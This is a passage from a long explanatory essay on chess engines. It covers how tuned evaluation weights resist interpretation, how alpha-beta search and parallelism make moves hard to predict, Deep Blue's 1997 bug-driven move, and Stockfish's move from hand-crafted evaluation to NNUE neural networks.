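| Weights | Both present | Only the first | Only the second |
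|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 and 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 140 and −100 | 40 | 140 | −100 |

A reader would conclude from the first row that the second feature is worthless and from the third that it is a serious weakness, yet all three engines would give the same score in almost every position they were trained on.

Only games in which one feature occurs without the other can distinguish the three pairs of weights, and there may be very few. Suppose the first feature occurs alone in five of the training games. On Texel's curve, the three pairs predict average results of 0.56, 0.50 and 0.71 for those games. If one of the five had ended in a loss instead of a win, the average would drop by 0.2, about as large as the whole range of predictions. How the value is split between the two features then depends on a blunder in a single fast game.

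A weight's value can also depend on where the tuner started. Texel's tuner changes one weight at a time. If the weights start at 140 and −100, any single step moves the total away from 40 in nearly every position where the features occur, so the tuner rejects it. The tuner would have to change both weights together to reach 40 and 0. The developer of Slow Chess noticed something similar when changing some values by hand and then retuning everything sometimes produced a better fit than the tuner had found by itself.

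Dart's suggestion of *regularization*, a penalty on large weights, would remove the more extreme solutions. If the penalty is on the squared weights, the best split is 20 and 20. This split is more stable, but it comes from the penalty and would be the same whichever feature helps to win games.

Österlund listed the tuner's ability to handle overlapping features as an advantage, since developers no longer had to keep their terms independent. That ability probably does help playing strength. But the developer of the engine XiniX, replying to Ratta in *Automatic evaluation parameters tuning*, described about a year of early, failed experiments with automatic learning. XiniX penalized a knight on a1 three times, for its square, its low mobility and its low *safe* mobility. The learned weights for such related terms became extreme or came out as very different combinations, and they never beat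 the hand-set weights.

Overlap also makes it risky to compare engines weight by weight. Slow Chess has a bonus for a won pawn race too, which its tuner set at 610, nearly four times Texel's 157. The gap between these weights may not match the difference in how the two engines score an actual race, because Slow Chess's score also includes separate bonuses for how close a passed pawn is to promotion and how free its path is.

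### The same pieces, valued twice

In *Tapered Evaluation and MSE (Texel Tuning)*, the forum poster Desperado (2021) showed how far a weight depends on the other weights by fitting the same piece values twice. Both runs used the same 1.9 million positions and the same starting values, but the first evaluation counted only material, while the second also included the engine's other terms.

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
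|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame, material only | 40 | 340 | 340 | 360 | 1,070 |
| Middlegame, full evaluation | 60 | 350 | 355 | 410 | 1,205 |
| Endgame, material only | 95 | 320 | 335 | 550 | 875 |
| Endgame, full evaluation | 65 | 310 | 315 | 545 | 845 |

The value of a middlegame pawn rose by half, and the queen's rose by 135 centipawns, although nothing about pawns or queens had changed. H. G. Muller, another poster in the thread, explained that the positional terms can partly mimic piece values and sometimes do so in the fit.

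Muller also pointed out that such numbers could hurt an engine's play. In the full evaluation, a middlegame queen is worth 385 centipawns more than two rooks, whereas Shannon's values put the rooks 100 ahead. If the training set contains few positions with a queen against two rooks, a strange ratio has almost no effect on the fit. In games, though, the engine would keep making bad trades against opponents that valued the pieces more accurately.

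Sven Schüle, who has written several engines, blamed the tuner instead. Desperado's version moved weights in steps of 5, and Schüle had always got the best results with steps of 1. The experienced developers in the thread could see every setting of the run, but they could not agree on why the numbers had come out as they did.

Some causes of a tuned weight's value lie outside the engine's code. In *Experiments in generating Texel Tuning data*, Pawel Osikowski describes a problem in tuning the engine Inanis. The only explanation he could find was that many of the training games had been adjudicated, meaning stopped early and given a result, well before any pawn promoted. Muller thought the quality of play also matters. Perfect players would draw every drawn position, even those where one side is under heavy pressure, so an engine could not learn from their games which positions lead opponents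 into mistakes. On this view, a tuned weight partly measures how often the players in the training games blunder.

A weight's best value also depends on the search that uses it. The Chess Programming Wiki's overview of automated tuning lists this as a drawback of fitting to results, since the fitted weights are not optimal once a search uses them. The queen on b7 is an example. If Texel's quiescence search included attacks on the queen as well as captures, it would often find the loss of the pawn on b2, and the best penalty would presumably be smaller.

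### Would a shorter evaluation be easier to read?

If overlapping terms cause the trouble, using fewer terms might help. Ingo Althöfer's 1993 theorem about small subsets of terms seems to give reason to hope so. In a December 2005 forum post quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Althöfer called finding and tuning such a set "one of the best arts". *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994), also by Althöfer, covers such approximations in matrix games and computer chess.

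A lemma in *Deterministic Factorization of Sparse Polynomials with Bounded Individual Degree* (2018), a paper on algebra, gives an idea of how one can prove that a good subset exists without finding it. Applied to chess, the proof goes roughly like this. Draw terms from the long evaluation at random, the heavier ones more often, and give every draw the same weight, scaled to keep the total unchanged. The resulting evaluation gives the right score on average, and the more draws it contains, the less it strays. To keep the error below a fraction ε of the total weight in all of m positions at once, it is enough to make about

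(log m) / ε²

draws, up to a constant factor. The number of terms in the original evaluation does not appear in the formula, so a very long evaluation needs no more draws than a moderately long one.

This lemma guarantees very little for an ordinary chess engine. With a standard constant, the number of random draws is 2 ln(2m)/ε². For Texel's 8.8 million training positions (m) and an error of a tenth of the total weight (ε = 0.1), that is about 3,300. Texel has only around 400 parameters, so the lemma does not guarantee a smaller set. A developer may still find a good small subset, for instance by using a penalty that pushes weights to zero, but even with such a penalty many weights may remain, as the shogi program Bonanza showed.

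In Desperado's runs, the material-only evaluation, which has just ten numbers, had an average squared error of 0.0886, compared with 0.0844 for the full evaluation. By that measure it is almost as good. Muller answered that the real test is the engine's Elo, and an engine that evaluated only material would have no basis for choosing between quiet moves until something was about to be captured.

The ten numbers are not easier to interpret, either. Without the other terms, the piece values shift to account for part of what those terms measured, which may be why the material-only fit gives an endgame pawn more than twice the value of a middlegame pawn. A simpler engine can have fewer weights to read, but each weight may then reflect more factors.

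### Correcting what one can read

Readable weights did let Österlund notice that something was wrong. The penalty for a queen on b7 should not generally exceed the value of a pawn, and any chess player can see the problem from one table entry. Österlund then formed a hypothesis, identified a class of positions that Texel would misjudge if the hypothesis was right, and suggested a specific rule for poisoned pawns as a remedy. Such a rule might apply the penalty only when an enemy rook can attack the queen and then take the pawn on b2. Tuning could then set a separate weight for other queens on b7. Österlund wrote only that the rule "could be profitable", so its value in Elo is unknown.

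The developer of Slow Chess made this kind of correction routine. To test an idea, such as a bonus for a bishop lined up with an enemy rook, the developer adds the term with a weight of zero, runs the tuner on the bishop terms, and checks how far the error drops. If it barely drops, the developer removes the term. More training games can also correct a suspicious value. The bonus for a knight that could move to an outpost (a protected square deep in enemy territory) was at first almost as high as the bonus for a knight already on one. With more training data, it fell to 17 in the middlegame, compared with 30 for the knight on the outpost.

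But the developer could not explain everything in the table. Next to the pawn race bonus is the comment "Tuner made these even bigger so who knows". Another entry gives a king in the endgame 7 centipawns for having seven moves and takes away 2 for having eight, with the comment "Why is it bad to have 8 king moves? Not near anything?" The developer sometimes overruled the tuner, but usually gave up or forgot in the end, because it was quicker to tune again and paste in the results. It was also hard to know which of the weird values were bad, since some might balance another term. Tuned values still made Slow Chess almost 200 Elo stronger over several versions, measured in games against itself.

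The Deep Blue team set most of the weights by hand and could start with a behaviour it wanted to change. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell recalled how grandmasters played against the machine and tried to pinpoint its weaknesses. They and the team then put each weakness into words and looked for a way to address it, which they often found. Some problems were hard to fix, however well the team understood them, because part of the program was built into the chips.

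One of those grandmasters, Joel Benjamin, later answered a question on the US Chess website about a pawn move that Deep Blue had played in the second game of the 1997 match. Benjamin had spent a lot of time forcing the machine into closed positions, where pawns block each other, and trying to get it to use "levers", pawn moves that challenge the enemy's pawns and can open the position. He wrote that the team may have set the value for levers unusually high to make sure that Deep Blue would play them. If so, a reader who found that number in the code might have taken it for an estimate of what a lever is worth, when the team had chosen it to change how the machine played.

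## If all the code is known, can the next move be predicted?

Reading an engine's evaluation does not reveal its next move, because the move depends on the search. According to the mathematics blog post *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (cp4space), Stockfish searches 50 million positions a second. A person checking one position a minute without stopping would need about 95 years to cover one second of that search.

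The person would also have to know which 50 million positions to check. An engine searches only a tiny fraction of the possible lines, and it selects them during the search, mostly through alpha-beta pruning, a transposition table and late move reductions.

### How the search picks its positions

*Alpha-beta pruning* returns the same value as minimax but skips replies that can no longer matter. Take the rook ending that Shannon's formula scored at +50, with White choosing between the pawn move to h3, the rook move to d7 and the rook check on d8. Black has 19 replies to the pawn move, 19 to the rook move and one to the check. Alpha-beta goes through them like this:

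1. Score the position after the pawn move and each of Black's 19 replies. The lowest score is −20, so White can count on at least −20. Programmers call this figure *alpha*.
2. Try the rook move to d7. Black's first reply, rook to b8, scores −40. Black can therefore hold White to −40 or less, and White already has −20 elsewhere, so drop the move without scoring the other 18 replies.
3. Try the check. The only reply scores −640, so drop this move too.

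That takes 21 scores, while minimax takes 39. A second figure, *beta*, serves the same purpose for Black. It is the score Black can already hold White to. When a White move scores higher than beta, the engine stops searching that position, because Black will avoid it.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the engine had taken the three moves in the opposite order, it would have scored all 39 positions. With b moves at every turn and an even depth of d plies, minimax scores b^d positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores only

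2 × b^(d/2) − 1

With 30 moves and six plies, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. Engines therefore estimate which moves are good before searching them. Campbell and colleagues describe how Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then the other moves in order of how central they were.

A small change in one score can change which move the engine plays. Suppose the −40 in step 2 were −15. The engine could no longer drop the rook move after one reply. It would have to score the other 18 replies, and since none of them is worse for White than −15, it would play the rook move instead of the pawn move.

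A *transposition table* helps the engine avoid searching the same position twice. White can push the h-pawn and then play the rook to d7, or play these moves in the opposite order, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. When the engine finishes searching a position, it stores the score, the search depth, the best move, and whether the score is exact or only a limit. For example, the −40 from the cut-off in step 2 is only an upper limit on White's score. When the engine next reaches the position, it uses the stored score if the earlier search was deep enough and the score is either exact or a limit that allows a cut-off. Otherwise, it searches the position again, trying the stored best move first.

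Chess engines store the scores of positions they have searched in a transposition table and reuse them when the same position comes up in another branch. A stored score often comes from a deeper search than the current branch calls for, so the value of one branch can depend on which branches the engine visited earlier. The table has a fixed size, so new entries overwrite old ones, and engines usually keep it from one move of the game to the next. Two copies of the same program can therefore have different tables when they search the same position.

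*Late move reductions* lean on the move ordering even more. The engine searches the first few moves to full depth and gives each later move a shallower search. If the shallow search beats alpha, the engine searches that move again at full depth. If it doesn't, the engine drops the move and never finds out what the full search would have found. In many engines the number of plies to cut grows with the logarithms of the remaining depth d and of the move's place m in the ordering, for example

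cut = ½ × ln d × ln m, rounded down

At a depth of 12, the engine searches the third move one ply less deeply and the twentieth three plies less deeply. Developers now tune search constants such as the ½ automatically.

Suppose that someone edits a weight and one score deep in the tree rises by a centipawn. Usually this changes little, but if the score crosses alpha, a cut-off disappears and the engine searches replies that it would have skipped. Those searches write new entries in the transposition table. Stockfish also keeps statistics on which moves have caused cut-offs and uses them to order moves elsewhere, so a move in an unrelated branch may slip from third place to eighth, and the formula then reduces its search depth by another ply. That ply may be the one that would have shown that the move wins a piece. Nobody can tell from the code which of these changes will affect the move the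 engine plays.

The Deep Blue team had similar trouble with a search that added depth instead of removing it. Forced moves earned credit for a line, and the search went deeper once that credit exceeded two plies. Campbell and colleagues ran a small version of the machine on two positions from the 1997 match, one full of forcing tactics and one that players would not normally consider tactical. At the twelfth round of deepening, the longest lines reached an estimated 29 to 39 plies in the first position and 30 to 40 in the second, and the team concluded that the second must be "rather tactical after all". The depths are estimates because the team could not directly measure how far the chips had searched. Although the team had designed the chips and written the search, it ran the machine to find out which lines would be extended.

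### Same code, different move

Running the program does not always settle the question either, because a second run may give a different move. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, explained one reason to Popyack, whose *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* (1996) reports from the first match. When two moves had equal scores, Deep Blue played the one it found first, which could vary because its processors did not always finish in the same order. Someone who had beaten it once therefore could not count on winning again by repeating the same moves. Campbell and colleagues call the parallel search non-deterministic and add that this made the system much harder to debug.

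Stockfish can also choose different moves from the same position on an ordinary computer. Its threads search the position in parallel and share one transposition table. The operating system decides when each thread runs, so a thread may find a useful entry on one run but look for it before it has been stored on the next. The difference can then spread through the search, as the effect of an edited weight can. Getting the same move every time requires using a single thread, starting with an empty table, and stopping the search at a fixed depth or number of positions.

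A time limit can change the move even on a single thread. Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum thread, posted Deep Blue's log for its 37th move in the second game of 1997:

| Round of deepening | Seconds elapsed | Preferred move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Queen to b6 | 53 |
| 10 | 33 | Queen to b6 | 55 |
| 11 | 182 | Bishop to e4 | 37 |
| 12 (unfinished) | 199 | Bishop to e4 | 37 |

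In round 11 the score of the queen move fell to 32, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which became one of the most famous of the match. With only a minute to think, it would have played the queen move. The search also partly determined how long it thought. Deep Blue normally stopped at a target time, but according to Campbell and colleagues it could keep going if the score of its best move had dropped 15 points or more since the previous round, and here the drop was 23.

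Stockfish's developers use the search's sensitivity to check changes to the code. A built-in benchmark searches a fixed set of about fifty positions to a fixed depth on one thread and prints the total number of positions visited. Developers record this number with each change. If an edit is meant only to tidy or speed up the program, a difference of even one shows that it has also changed what the engine does. Volunteers' computers on Fishtest run the benchmark before playing any games and reject a version whose count differs from the developer's.

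The count works well as a signature because even a tiny change in behaviour nearly always alters a cut-off somewhere. But it does not show what has changed or whether the engine now plays better. It also does not detect changes to code that the benchmark never runs, such as the rules for using the clock or coordinating several threads.

### What the code does guarantee

A reader of the code can know some things about an engine's play without running it. Alpha-beta search returns the same value as minimax at the same depth, because it skips only replies to moves that a player would already reject. This is guaranteed for the plain algorithm, without reductions or scores reused from deeper searches.

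An engine with a correct move generator plays only legal moves. Programmers check the generator by counting the move sequences it produces. From the starting position there are 20 possible sequences of one ply, 400 of two and 8,902 of three, so a generator that gives any other total has a bug.

The strongest guarantee covers endings with few pieces. A *tablebase*, built by working backwards from all the checkmates, lists every position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. Deep Blue had tables for every position with five or fewer pieces, kings and pawns included, and for some with six. Each entry was a single bit recording whether the side to move would lose. Among several drawn positions, the machine picked the one its evaluation function scored highest, so the tables determined the result but not always the move. In the 1997 match, only the fourth game came near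 an ending that needed the tables, and simpler patterns stored on the chips would have been enough there.

Engine developers have given up guarantees to gain strength. Campbell and colleagues wanted Deep Blue to have "insurance" against simple errors by searching every line to a reasonable minimum depth. They left out the main pruning methods then under study, and a three-minute search covered all lines to 12.2 plies on average. In 2001 they conceded that pruning might have made the search significantly better. Stockfish, which is far stronger than Deep Blue, does not guarantee that it will search every line to a minimum depth.

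Even a search with a guaranteed depth has a horizon. Popyack's advice for beating Deep Blue was to work out how deep it searched and set a trap just beyond that depth. A reader of the code knows that such traps exist, but finding one is much harder because Deep Blue's horizon was about 12 plies away in some lines and perhaps 40 in others. The handover from the general-purpose processors to the chips added further blind spots because the two searched by different rules.

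The *fortress* is a purer case. It is a position in which one side is far behind in material but the other side cannot break through. In an example from The Independent's *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, Black's rooks and bishop are permanently stuck behind a wall of pawns, and White cannot lose if it just waits. White can also capture on a5, which gains material but opens the wall. An evaluation that counts pieces gives White a terrible score for waiting. Searching deeper helps little, because after ten more moves of waiting the same pieces are on the board and the score is just as bad.

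Anyone who reads an evaluation function and finds no term for blocked positions can predict this type of mistake. The newspaper quotes Hsu as admitting that a grandmaster had the advantage in some kinds of position and that "we don't know how to program such positions yet". Hsu would not say which kinds, and the wall of pawns was the newspaper's guess.

But nobody can list all the fortresses in advance. To prove that a position is a fortress, someone has to show that no sequence of moves ever breaks through, which is the kind of problem people use engines to solve. A programmer could add a rule that handles this wall of pawns, but the engine would still misjudge others.

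### Deep Blue's random move

On May 3, 1997, Deep Blue was losing the first game of its rematch with Kasparov, playing black. The game score in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* ends with Deep Blue's 44th move, rook to d1, and Kasparov's reply, pawn to g7. The IBM team then resigned.

In the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell told Foo that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a completely different one at the last second. "Due to a bug in the program," Campbell said, "it had played a random move."

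Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted by another poster in Hyatt's thread, matches Campbell's account and adds detail. Deep Blue had selected a rook move to f5. The same bug had already made Deep Blue Jr., the smaller version, give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The bug was related to how the program handled time control. It had "haunted us for over a month" when Joe Hoane, the team's third member, fixed it on the night after the first game.

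Another explanation, from *Man vs Machine* on Kasparov's website, is that Deep Blue could not determine a desirable move and so resorted to a fail-safe. This is hard to reconcile with Hsu's account, in which the program chose a perfectly good move and then failed to play it. Hsu and Campbell built the machine and could examine it the same evening, so their version is more trustworthy.

Kasparov's interpretation of the move is less certain. Nate Silver tells the story in *The Signal and the Noise*, and Boyd retells it in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*. On this account, Kasparov spent the evening studying the move, using a computer to look for its purpose. He decided that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that the natural moves would lose as well. The bug thus convinced him that he faced a superior intelligence, and that belief contributed to his defeat in the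 match. In the second game he resigned a position that he might have drawn. Campbell theorizes that he never looked for the draw because he assumed that the machine would not have allowed one.

Kasparov denies the part about the bug. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his play. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarises Kasparov's own book, *Deep Thinking*, as saying that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are lost. He agrees that he missed the draw in the second game because he was not looking for chances that he thought a computer would have spotted. Only Kasparov can say what he was thinking, but his website also repeats Silver's version.

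Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty and had proofread Hsu's manuscript, at first called the random move "nonsense" and asked who would program an engine to do such a thing. Another poster, syzygy, recalled that Hyatt had also suggested the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have required a very deep search. After seeing the passages from the book, Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug, but he still rejected the claim that it had rattled Kasparov.

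Years later, an expert on chess programs interpreted the move much as Silver says Kasparov did. From the outside, a move caused by a bug can look like a strong engine's deepest play. The IBM team had all the code but was not much better placed. For over a month, it knew that the bug existed and roughly where it was, but could not predict when it would occur next. A benchmark like Stockfish's would probably have missed the bug, because a search to a fixed depth does not use the clock.

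### Predicting the winner without the moves

People had good reason to expect brilliant moves from Deep Blue without knowing which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds smarter than one's own. An observer who could always predict a stronger player's next move could play those moves and be just as strong. A weaker player therefore cannot always predict the moves, but can still be confident about who will win.

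Yudkowsky compares a chess grandmaster with a machine that moves at random. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move the grandmaster might make, such as 30% to one and 20% to another. Someone then builds a machine that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer is equally unsure of the grandmaster's next move and the machine's, but expects the grandmaster to win and the machine to blunder before long. The prediction of a win must therefore rest on the belief that whatever the grandmaster plays will tend to be good, rather than on the probabilities of individual moves.

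The 1997 match allows a rough test of where confidence about the winner comes from. Before the match, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch, noted that Kasparov's rating had reached an all-time high of 2820, while the IBM team had prepared in secret. The full 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov, and had lost 4–2. Kasparov's score of two thirds corresponds to a rating gap of 120 points under the Elo formula.

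Suppose a forecaster had then seen the plans for the new machine, which would search about twice as many positions per second as the old one. With 30 moves per position and perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta by about 5.5, so doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a ply is worth 50 to 70 Elo, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. The faster hardware should therefore have added 20 to 30 Elo and left Kasparov about 95 Elo ahead, with an expected score of 3.8 points out of 6.

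He scored 2.5. If half the games end in draws, luck moves a six-game score by about 0.9 either way, so the forecast was off by one and a half times the usual error, which is acceptable. The doubling of speed came from the plans, and the size of the gap came from past games. The Elo value of an extra ply also had to come from results, because it isn't written in a program's code.

The plans also included a redesigned evaluation with about 1,600 new features, for which the forecast has no figure. The team spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation, and it may have mattered more than the speed. The only public sign of its value was that Deep Blue Jr. had beaten two grandmasters, each by 1.5 to 0.5.

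Reading the code is enough to predict a result when a guarantee applies. An engine with a complete tablebase for king and rook against king will win that ending from any won position, against any opponent, and nobody needs to check its past games to know this.

Kasparov relied on the past behaviour of computers to predict Deep Blue's moves, and he was wrong. Greengard told Foo that in the second game Kasparov set a trap of a kind that computers always fell for. Albert Silver writes in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) that most programs of the time would have sent the queen after pawns on move 36, giving Black counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns on b5 and then played the bishop to e4. Kasparov suspected human help, but when Silver gave the position to three leading engines in 2015, all made the same pawn exchange.

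Someone reading the code might at least have expected the plan behind the move. Campbell and colleagues describe a feature that credited a rook with about half the value of an open file when the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, and they call this feature critically important in that game. By move 25, Deep Blue had both rooks on the a-file behind a pawn that could capture on b5, but it did not make the capture until move 36. The feature gives a reason to double the rooks and wait, but not to capture on move 36 in particular.

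In the sixth and last game, Kasparov again relied on how machines usually played. He later said he allowed a knight sacrifice on e6 because computers do not give up a piece for a pawn unless they calculate a concrete return. Deep Blue took on e6 at once and won in 19 moves. Kasparov concluded that the team had put the sacrifice into the opening book, the list of prepared moves that the machine plays without searching. If he was right, anyone who had read the book before the game could have predicted the move.

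## What changed when a neural network took over evaluation?

Deep Blue's features and most of its weights came from people. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest in nine hours of games against itself. In a match published in December 2017, it played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. In twelve more 100-game matches, each from a different popular opening, it won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero was about 100 points ahead in the first match and about 80 points ahead across the other twelve.

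It is hard to say how much of this lead came from the evaluation. AlphaZero evaluated positions with a deep neural network, but it also used a different search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the tree mainly along moves the network rates as promising. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

Stockfish could not just use such a network, because deep networks are slow. According to cp4space, Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, evaluates about 40,000 positions a second, compared with 100 million for Stockfish with its hand-crafted evaluation. At Leela's speed, an alpha-beta search would lose most of its depth.

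The solution came from shogi, where programs such as Bonanza already had millions of fitted weights for combinations of a king with other pieces. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed a small network that takes similar combinations as input and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. It is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the initials are in reverse order). Hisayori Noda built it into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chess Programming Wiki. Another shogi programmer, Motohiro Isozaki, had predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 Elo stronger, and he was nearly right.

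### How the network scores a position

Each input to the 2020 network is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is my king on g1 and my rook on d1?" The question combines a king's square with the kind and square of one other piece. There are ten kinds of piece, five of one's own and five of the opponent's, since kings don't count. One extra, unused input for each king square is left over from shogi. That makes

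64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs

The network uses two such lists, one for each king. In the rook ending from Shannon's formula, there are 13 pieces on the board besides the kings, so 13 inputs in each list are 1 and the rest are 0.

For every input, the first layer stores a column of 256 weights. The engine adds up the columns for the inputs that are 1, plus 256 constants, which gives 256 numbers for each king. Three much smaller layers turn these 512 numbers into a score:

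| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (applied once for each king) | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 |
| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The small layers together have 17,440 weights, or about 17,500 parameters including their constants. More than 99.8% of the network's weights are in the first layer. Multiplying out that whole layer would take 21 million multiplications, and the network would be far too slow if the engine had to do this for every position.

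Instead, the engine keeps the 512 sums from the previous position and updates them. Suppose White plays the rook from d1 to d7. In the list for White's king, the input for a rook on d1 goes from 1 to 0 and the input for a rook on d7 from 0 to 1. The engine subtracts the d1 column from the sums and adds the d7 column. If one of the 256 sums was 85, and the two columns have 12 and 40 in that place, the new sum is 85 − 12 + 40 = 113. The engine does the same for Black's king, where the rook counts as an enemy piece. The move takes 1,024 additions and subtractions.

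If the rook then captures the pawn on e7, the engine also subtracts the pawn's column from each list. A king move takes more computation. When White's king moves, every input in White's list changes, so the engine has to add up all the columns for that king again. Black's list stays the same unless the king captures something. When the search takes a move back, the engine undoes the changes.

The rest of the calculation, which *Stockfish NNUE* gives in the words of the programmer Ronald de Man, goes like this:

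1. Put the 256 numbers of the side to move first and the opponent's second. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 127 with 127.
2. Multiply the 512 numbers by the second layer's weights, add its constants and divide by 64. Limit the 32 results to the same range.
3. Do the same with the third layer.
4. Multiply the last 32 numbers by the output weights, add a constant and divide by 16.

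The limits at 0 and 127 make the effect of a piece depend on the other pieces. If two pieces each add 100 to a number that starts at 0, either one alone brings it to 100, but both together bring it only to 127. Without the limits, the four layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Some of the network's behaviour follows directly from this design. It has no input for castling rights, so it gives the same score to two positions that differ only in whether White may still castle. The search applies the rules of chess, so it may still distinguish the two positions.

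The 2020 code numbers the squares from Black's side by rotating the board 180 degrees, apparently another leftover from shogi. It should flip the board from top to bottom instead. As a result, a black king on g8 uses the weights for a white king on b1, although its true counterpart is a white king on g1. Swapping the colours of all the pieces and flipping the board gives the same position with the roles reversed, but the network's score can change. A reader could work this out from one line of code without looking at the weights.

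Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, describes a later network that got rid of the problem by mirroring the board, where necessary, so that each king is always on files e to h. This also halved the size of the first layer.

### What the network learned from

Texel's method fits weights to game results, but the first Stockfish networks learned mainly from search scores. Developers had the classical version of Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to reproduce the score from each search. The network thus learned to estimate in one step the score the hand-crafted evaluation would give several plies later.

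Stockfish's trainer can also mix in the result of the game:

target = λ × σ(s) + (1 − λ) × R

Here s is the search score, σ is an S-shaped curve like Texel's, R is the result, and λ sets the balance between them. If the search puts White 100 centipawns ahead, which is 0.66 on Texel's curve, but White goes on to lose, the target is 0.46 with λ at 0.7. With λ at 0, training would be much the same as Texel's method, but with a network in place of the weighted sum. Xu (2023, *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651*) began training one network with λ at 1, so only the search scores counted.

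The trainer adjusts the weights by *backpropagation*, which works back from the output through each layer to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Producing the scores takes far more computing than the training itself because, as cp4space points out, every training position needs a search, and every search evaluates thousands of positions.

Once a network plays better than the hand-crafted evaluation, developers can use it in the searches that score positions for the next network. A commenter on cp4space's post believed that all the base networks in the official version of Stockfish had come from repeating this process. The first scores in the chain still came from features that people had named.

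That link soon weakened. In June 2021 Stockfish adopted a network trained on data from Leela, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). Leela's own network had learned from games it played against itself, without imitating a hand-crafted evaluation. In the forum thread *NNUE training set generation*, McMonigle said that Leela had scored most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network. Another poster said that recent networks had started from earlier ones, so some influence of the old scores may have persisted for a while. Xu's 2023 network, however, started from scratch.

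Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion positions of Leela data, and Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions. According to the Stockfish project, a strong Leela network rescored all the positions used for version 19. Rescoring removes inconsistencies between scores from different sources, but any systematic mistake in that Leela network's scores is likely to end up in Stockfish's.

Some weights also get a final adjustment based on game results. The poster in McMonigle's thread said that SPSA, which Stockfish's developers use to tune search constants, had improved the two most recent networks at the time. Xu (2024) made another network by combining changes from two SPSA runs (*Dev Builds » 20240820-1859*).

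### From two evaluations to one

The network became part of Stockfish's official code on August 6, 2020. In the main test, the version with the network won 24,193 fast games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a gain of 93 Elo. With eight threads and more time, the gain was 89, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. The network roughly halved the number of positions the engine could search per second, but its scores were good enough to more than make up for the lost speed.

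At first, users had to switch the network on. Later that month, the developers made it the default, in a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly even and the hand-crafted evaluation when one side was far ahead. The hand-crafted evaluation was faster and usually good enough in lopsided positions, and the change gained about 20 Elo. Vizvezdenec (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*, then made the choice of evaluation depend on the number of pawns too, because positions with more pawns are usually harder to evaluate.

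Stockfish 12 came out on September 2 with both the handwritten evaluation and the neural network. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put its lead over Stockfish 11 at about 130 Elo, some of which came from retuning the rest of the engine.

The developers kept the hand-crafted evaluation for nearly three years but stopped improving it. They had hoped it might suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but by their own account neither happened. By 2023 the engine used it only in positions where one side's material advantage was nearly decisive. The commit that deleted it, reproduced by Next Chess Move, reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the engine without it was 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo weaker. The developers accepted the loss because they no longer wanted to maintain the code.

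The commit that removed Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation has a Unix timestamp of 1689109009, which is the evening of July 11, 2023, in Universal Time, as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) shows. Buchwald (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, cleaned up what was left two days later. By July 14, users in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) had noticed that the option to turn the network off was gone. A passage from the project's wiki, copied in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*, is therefore wrong to date the removal to August 2023. The first official release without the hand-crafted evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in early 2024.

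Deleting the classical evaluation weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo because the engine hardly used it any more. According to the same wiki passage, the classical evaluation is about 250 Elo weaker than the network, so using it for every position would have weakened the engine far more. An engine 250 Elo weaker than its opponent scores about 19 points in 100 games.

The gap at the merge was only about 90 Elo, so much of the 250 comes from later work. Developers kept improving the networks and tuned the search to work with them, but left the hand-crafted evaluation unchanged. A user named Ben Krik, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, tried Stockfish 16 without its network and estimated that in fast games it was 30 to 40 Elo stronger than the last version before NNUE. The newer search evidently helped the old evaluation a little. Another three years of work on that evaluation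 might have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much, because the gains from tuning had become so small.

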